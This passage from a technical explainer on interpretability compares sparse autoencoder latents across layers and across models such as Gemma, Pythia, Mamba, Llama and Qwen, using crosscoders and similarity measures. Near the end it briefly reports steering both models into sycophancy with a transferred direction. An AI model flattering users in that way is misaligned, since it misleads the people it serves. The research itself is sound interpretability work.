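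Where the SAEs are placed helps explain the result for GPT-2. Its layer-0 SAE takes the residual stream before the first block, when each vector contains only the embeddings of the token and its position, so no latent there can reflect context. This may also be why 91% of the GPT-2 latents that respond almost entirely to one word are at layer 0, while in Gemma-2-2B such latents are spread over many layers.

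Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 leading directions of the decoders at adjacent layers of GPT-2. After the best alignment, the average cosine between the two sets was 0.26 from layer 0 to layer 1 and 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 2. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would give about 0.2, so the decoders at layers 0 and 1 had almost nothing in common by this measure.

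Laptev and colleagues recorded which matched predecessors were active whenever a latent in Gemma 2 2B was active. Up to about layer 5, many latents had no active predecessor. In the middle layers, the sources of latents were fairly stable. After layer 18, fewer latents came from the MLP alone and more came only from the previous layer's residual stream, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features.

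Balagansky and colleagues found that matched latents in the same model almost never had the same description before layer 10, but shared one more often after it. The uneven numbers of active latents in the early SAEs probably explain part of this, because matching predicted the next layer better when the researchers chose SAEs with similar numbers of active latents. Descriptions stayed noticeably similar for about five layers when matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20.

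These results suggest that late latents in Gemma mostly persist, whereas Balcells and colleagues found the most turnover in the late layers of GPT-2. Both the models and the criteria for matching latents differ. When a latent splits, it can easily keep a high decoder cosine with one of the resulting latents while its correlation with each of them falls below 0.95.

Some of the difference between latents at different layers comes from training rather than depth, since SAEs trained with different seeds learn somewhat different latents even at the same layer. Two SAEs at adjacent layers could differ this much even if the block between them left the residual stream unchanged. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train several SAEs at each layer and compare the share of latents that match between layers with the share that match within a layer.

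### Copying and use

Suppose block 3 writes a feature into the stream and no later block reads it or writes along its direction. The feature is still part of every later vector, so an SAE at any later layer can reduce its reconstruction error by representing it. We could find nearly the same latent at ten layers in a row, with decoder cosines close to 1, even though the model computed the feature once and no later block used it.

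A long chain of matching latents across layers therefore doesn't show repeated computation. Ablating the latent is also inconclusive, because it removes the direction from the stream for all later layers at once. To test whether one block uses a feature, researchers would have to remove the direction from only that block's input, leave the stream itself unchanged, and check whether the block's output changes.

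### Ablation at different depths

Cho and colleagues' ablations also show how the effect of removing a single-token latent, whose decoder direction resembles one token's embedding, varies with depth. The table gives the average change in that token's logit for the first and last quarters of the layers.

| Model and SAEs | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
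| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 |

Ablating a latent in a late layer leaves fewer subsequent layers to restore the missing information. It may also remove more information, since activations tend to be larger where the residual stream's vectors are longer. Cho and colleagues matched their control latents for activation strength within each SAE, but this doesn't correct for differences between layers.

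Early ablations had more effect than late ones on the layers between the ablation and the output. The researchers measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the stream at each later layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Total disruption was 4 to 16 times greater for early ablations, but much of the difference could come simply from their having more later layers to disturb. In a model with 26 layers, a latent in the first quarter has about eight times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter.

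The pattern in the final output doesn't hold for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B with the LlamaScope SAEs, the average drop was largest at layer 1, where it was 1.83, which cuts the token's odds by 84%. It varied between about 0.3 and 1.0 from layer 2 to layer 29, and was 0.11 at layer 30.

These drops seem to conflict with Cho and colleagues' description of LlamaScope latents as locally redundant. They based that description on the token's rank, which usually stayed near its original value when measured with the logit lens at the layer of the ablation, before any later layer could compensate. A token that leads by a wide margin can lose much of its score and still rank first. "Redundant" here means that the rest of the vector is enough to keep the token near its original rank at that layer, even though its final score can fall considerably.

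Part of the drop also comes from the direction itself. At layer 1 of Llama, Cho and colleagues ablated other latents whose decoder directions were as close as possible to the token's embedding. Ablating them lowered the score by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token latents in the same test. Few other latents came near the same cosine, so the match was poor, and a closer one might have explained more of the drop.

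Comparisons within one language model show more clearly how much the results depend on the SAE. In the two Gemma models, there were 627 cases where a Gemma Scope SAE and a BatchTopK SAE both had a latent for the same token at the same layer. Ablating the BatchTopK latent disrupted later layers nearly twice as much as ablating the Gemma Scope latent. The activation function doesn't seem to explain this difference. In a separate test at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of equal width, JumpReLU latents had larger effects than TopK latents. Lowering k from 100 to 25 in the TopK SAEs made the average drop about four times as large, while changing the sparsity of the JumpReLU SAEs made almost no difference.

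The choice of SAE matters more for some tokens than for others. In Gemma-2-2B, the number of later layers an ablation disturbed differed by at most two between Gemma Scope and BatchTopK SAEs in 93% of pairs for code and mathematics tokens, but in only 29% for function words. At layer 22, ablating the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's score by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

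## Comparing latents across models and architectures

The cosine between two decoder directions is usually meaningless if they come from different models. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B's has 3,584, so the cosine between their decoder directions is undefined. Even when the dimensions match, two training runs can store the same feature along unrelated directions, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model is an exception, since the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and probably keeps most of its directions.

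Two kinds of comparison don't depend on the axes. We can check whether two latents activate on the same tokens, or whether the latents in each dictionary have the same relations to one another, such as "Monday" lying closer to "Tuesday" than to "physics".

### Pairing latents by their tokens

Researchers first run the same text through both models. If the models split text into tokens differently, researchers also have to align the tokens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) does this by extending whichever model's current stretch of text is shorter until both stretches match. For example, if one model splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and the other into "unbeliev" and "able", the method adds "believ" to the first model's "un" to match the second model's "unbeliev". *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) applies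 the method to four models and reads each model's vector at the last token of its stretch.

The next step is to record every latent's activation on every aligned token and compute the Pearson correlation for each pair of latents, one from each model:

r = mean((a − ā)(a′ − ā′)) / (sd(a) × sd(a′))

Here ā and ā′ are the latents' mean activations and sd is the standard deviation. A cruder alternative is the Jaccard similarity, the region overlap used in the comparison of training runs. It depends only on whether each latent is on. The matching procedure then pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the highest-scoring latent in the second.

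In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents by correlation in this way, using only models with the same tokeniser. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose two latents had no word in common among their five most strongly activating tokens, and pairs in which one latent was also matched to others. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained, so the results describe the best-matched part of each dictionary.

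### Comparing the paired dictionaries

Once the latents are paired, two measures can compare the geometry of their decoder directions without a common set of axes.

Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares the decoder directions of paired latents from two models. It puts each model's directions in a table with one row per pair, then reduces each table to the dimensions in which the rows vary most. Next, it finds a weighted sum of each table's columns such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs. It repeats this for further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations to get the score.

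Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two dictionaries by listing the distance between every pair of latents within each one. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the distances have the same order in both.

Suppose model B stores the same three latents as model A, but rotated by 90 degrees:

| Latent | Direction in model A | Direction in model B |
|---|---|---|
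| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The cosine between the two directions is 0 for every latent. But in both models, the distances are 1.41 between latents 1 and 2, 0.89 between 1 and 3, and 0.63 between 2 and 3, so RSA gives 1. If we pair the latents wrongly by swapping 1 and 2 in model B, RSA falls to 0.5.

SVCCA gives a score of 1 for both the correct pairing and the wrong one, because two weighted columns can fit any three points perfectly. A high score therefore means little without a baseline. Lan and colleagues compared each score with the average score for randomly shuffled pairs.

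The highest scores came from the middle layers. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The RSA score may be low partly because most directions in a space this large are nearly orthogonal. Nearly all distances between unit-length directions are then about 1.41, and small random differences determine much of their ranking.

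Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents about a single topic. The table shows the results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m. The last column gives the average size of the correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers, about 0.8/√n.

| Topic | Pairs (n) | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | 0.8/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
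| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

All six topics score far above their shuffled baselines, but the baselines are surprisingly low. If SVCCA kept ten dimensions of each space, shuffled pairs would score about √(10/n), or 0.21 for the 228 latents about time. The baselines instead closely match the last column, which suggests that the scores depend on a single dimension of each space. If so, an SVCCA of 0.70 shows that the paired latents line up along one main dimension but gives little information about the rest of the geometry.

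The scores also depended on how the latents were paired. For layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, removing the pairs with repeated partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

### Transformers and state-space models

A state-space model such as Mamba has no attention layers. It compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state, which it updates at every token. Its blocks still add their outputs to a residual stream, so researchers can train the same kind of SAE on that stream.

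In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has the same tokeniser, training data and residual stream width (768 dimensions). They trained ReLU SAEs with 24,576 latents after every block and recorded activations on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any latent at any layer of Mamba. They repeated the search against a Pythia model trained from a different seed, and against new SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

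| Where the partner comes from | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score occurred even when only the SAEs changed. Changing the architecture as well as the seed lowered the average by 0.02. This may slightly understate the difference, because Mamba has twice as many layers, so each match has twice as many candidates.

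Matching individual neurons instead of SAE latents gave correlations close to zero. Matched latents tended to be at the same relative depth in both models, so a latent at layer 4 of 12 in Pythia usually matched one around layer 8 of 24 in Mamba.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They reduced every activation to on or off, then matched each Mamba latent to the Pythia latent with the highest Jaccard similarity. The similarities of these matches ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. They called a Mamba latent "aligned" if its match had a similarity above 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 latents (99.98%) met this threshold.

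The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the distribution and acknowledge that they had no chance baseline. Even at the top of the range, 59% of the tokens that activate either latent activate only one of them.

Suppose two latents are independent and each is on for 1% of the 10 million tokens, or 100,000 tokens. By chance, both are on for 1% of those, or about 1,000 tokens. At least one is on for about 100,000 + 100,000 − 1,000 = 199,000 tokens, so the overlap is 1,000/199,000, or about 0.005. Choosing the best of 32,768 independent candidates raises this only to about 0.006. For latents this sparse, an overlap of 0.35 would be very strong evidence of a relationship.

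But the baseline rises steeply with the firing rate. For two independent latents that are each on for a share p of tokens, the expected overlap is

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Share of tokens on | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 52% | 0.35 |
| 58% | 0.41 |

If a Pythia latent is always on, its overlap with any Mamba latent equals the Mamba latent's firing rate. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report firing rates, so dense latents could explain their result. The narrow range of scores makes this more likely, because sparse latents should include some near-perfect matches, at least for single words, and no overlap exceeded 0.42. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, more than 30% of the Pythia latents had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95.

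The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 latents for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. A larger dictionary has more candidates, which can raise the highest overlap. But it can also split a broad latent into narrower ones, which lowers the highest overlap, for example to 0.25 if the latent splits into four equal parts.

In one case that Nagaraj and colleagues examined in detail, a Mamba latent responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses and hyphens in school grades, while its Pythia partner responded only to the times. They hypothesize that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated items. The difference in dictionary size could also explain the result, because a dictionary with fewer latents might combine unrelated items too.

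The assumption of independence also fails on real text. A latent for football and a latent for dates will often be active in the same articles, even if neither model represents a connection between them. A better baseline would shift one model's activation record by several thousand tokens relative to the other's. This preserves each latent's firing rate and bursts of activity, but the two models' activations are no longer matched on the same passage.

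### Latents tied to one token

If a latent in each of two models activates exactly when the current token is "river", the two latents have an overlap of 1, regardless of how the models process the word. Every language model receives the current token as input, so an SAE can learn such latents in almost any model, including the random transformers that Heap and colleagues tested.

When Wang and colleagues inspected their matches, the pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a word, a suffix or a punctuation mark. Pairs for more complex concepts usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, so ranking by correlation puts the least informative matches first. Two latents for the same theme can respond most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation even if the same label fits both.

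The simplest matches also raise the average. If the top 30% of Pythia latents had an average correlation of 0.98 with their Mamba partners, the other 70% would need to average only about 0.64 for the overall average to be 0.74.

One way to remove this effect is to compare two latents only on occurrences of the same token, much as Minegishi and colleagues did within one model. If both latents are on for one sense of a word and off for another, both models must have used the context.

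### Crosscoders for a base model and its fine-tuned version

Pairing latents after training leaves many unmatched, and it is hard to tell whether the other model lacks the feature or its SAE failed to learn it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposed training one crosscoder on both models. This works like a cross-layer crosscoder, except that each latent has one decoder vector per model. If a latent's decoder vector has near-zero length for the base model but not for the fine-tuned model, the latent seems to represent something that fine-tuning added.

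In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that many of these latents are artifacts of the crosscoder's L1 penalty, which applies to a latent's contributions to both models.

The first kind of error, complete shrinkage, occurs when the penalty reduces a weak contribution to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and λ is 0.4. The penalty lowers each contribution by λ/2 = 0.2, as it did for a single latent in an ordinary SAE. The chat contribution becomes 0.8 and the base contribution becomes 0, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model.

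In the second, latent decoupling, other latents represent the feature in the base model. As with features shared between layers, one shared latent gives the same penalty and reconstruction as two separate latents with the same contributions, so the crosscoder may learn a chat-only latent and a base-only one instead. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

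To detect both errors, they developed Latent Scaling. It takes the latent's activations f and its chat direction d, and finds the multiple β of f × d that best fits one model's activation vectors h:

β = Σ f (d · h) / Σ f²‖d‖²

The sums run over tokens. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's β is near 0 for a truly chat-specific latent and near 1 for one equally present in both models. The same test detects shrinkage when applied to the base model's reconstruction error, and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction.

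Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With an L1 penalty, 3,176 latents looked chat-only, but most failed these tests. With BatchTopK, most of the latents that looked chat-only passed. BatchTopK has no penalty that shrinks weak contributions, and its limit on the number of active latents favors one shared latent over two separate ones.

They also tested whether the latents explain the chat model's behaviour. They added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. They ranked 3,176 latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder by the relative length of their chat directions. Early in a response, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1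 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the important latents, but a ranking by Latent Scaling did.

Some chat-specific latents activated on harmful requests, false statements by the user, or questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% of all the chat-specific latents activated mainly on the special tokens that separate the turns of a conversation.

Even a correctly identified model-specific latent can be hard to interpret. In the preliminary note *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that such latents tend to be dense and polysemantic.

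### Crosscoders for unrelated models

A crosscoder tends to learn shared latents rather than model-specific ones, because a latent that reduces both models' errors is more useful than one that reduces only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder therefore reserves some latents for each model by fixing their decoder directions for the other model at zero. On artificial data with known features, this design found more of the model-specific features than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives.

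A latent reserved for one model is exclusive by construction, so further tests are needed to show whether the other model lacks the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then steered both models and had a language model judge how similar the effects were.

When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the latent with the highest exclusivity score for Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and the one for Llama represented American exceptionalism. Steering with each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The Qwen latent appeared in all three training runs, but the Llama latent appeared in only two. Most of the reserved latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour,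 so they recommend the method for finding candidates to test.

They also stress that "exclusive" refers to how a model represents knowledge. Llama may know just as much about the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a single direction that works like Qwen's.

Ognev and colleagues instead aimed to build a single dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent should mean the same thing in all four. In half of the training steps, the active latents are selected using all four models together. In the other half, they are selected using one model chosen at random, which trains its encoder to work without the others.

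If latents are selected jointly for all the models, part of any correlation between the models comes from the shared selection. Ognev and colleagues therefore also selected latents separately for each model. The typical correlation between models was then 1.8 times as high as for separately trained SAEs whose latents were paired afterwards. Of the 128 latents selected per token for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four models.

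The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did on average. But it was trained to reconstruct every model's activations from each model's latents, so the high agreement shows that a common dictionary is possible but doesn't show that SAEs trained separately on each model would learn the same one.

In a more informative later test, they froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for a model that had not been used to build it. When they left out each of the four original models in turn, the new encoder and decoder explained about 98% as much variance as the omitted model's own SAE. The latents' effects agreed less well between models than their activations did. Scores for how well each latent's effect on the output matched its meaning had an average correlation of only 0.48.

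### Universality and its alternatives

According to the universality hypothesis, different models learn similar features. In a strong version, each model learns the same features. Lan and colleagues defend a weaker version, in which parts of the models' feature spaces have similar geometry even if individual latents differ.

Matches between SAEs could arise for reasons other than universality. Both models process the same text during the comparison, and words that occur together can make unrelated latents fire together. SAEs with the same kind of training loss may also learn the same simple, common patterns. Comparison with shuffled pairs can't distinguish these explanations from universality, because correctly paired latents would agree more than shuffled ones in every case.

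The neurons in Wang and colleagues' comparison responded to the same text but hardly correlated, which is some evidence that shared text isn't the whole explanation. The comparison doesn't rule out a bias in the SAEs, and to do that, researchers need to train the same kind of SAE on an untrained model.

Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with SAEs trained on a randomised version of the model. Their similarity was very low, and only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters. This supports universality, but less strongly than it seems to, because these SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, and with SAEs of this kind only 2–4% of pairs passed even for trained models. The public SAEs in the main experiments were trained on about 8 billion tokens, and 20–30% of their pairs passed. A repeat with well-trained SAEs and latents that depend on context would be a much better test.

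Interventions offer evidence that is hard to attribute to shared text. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a sycophancy direction in Llama without using a crosscoder, then translated it into Qwen's space through a crosscoder's shared latents. Steering with the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in a similar way. No single latent had a cosine above 0.38 with the original direction, so the transfer depended on a combination of latents. The crosscoder had been trained to align the two models by reconstructing their activations, but not to reproduce the effects of steering.

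Shared training data could still explain the similarity. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same corpus, so comparing them shows that many latents recur across architectures, but not that they would recur with different training data. Some researchers would count this as universality, since the structure of language may be what leads models to similar features, though that is different from claiming that any capable model must learn those features.

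Missing matches are equally hard to interpret, because even two SAEs trained on the same model have many latents that don't match. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this happens because the SAEs divide the same curved feature at different points. If so, comparing whole groups of latents would be fairer, provided that researchers choose the groups before they look for matches.
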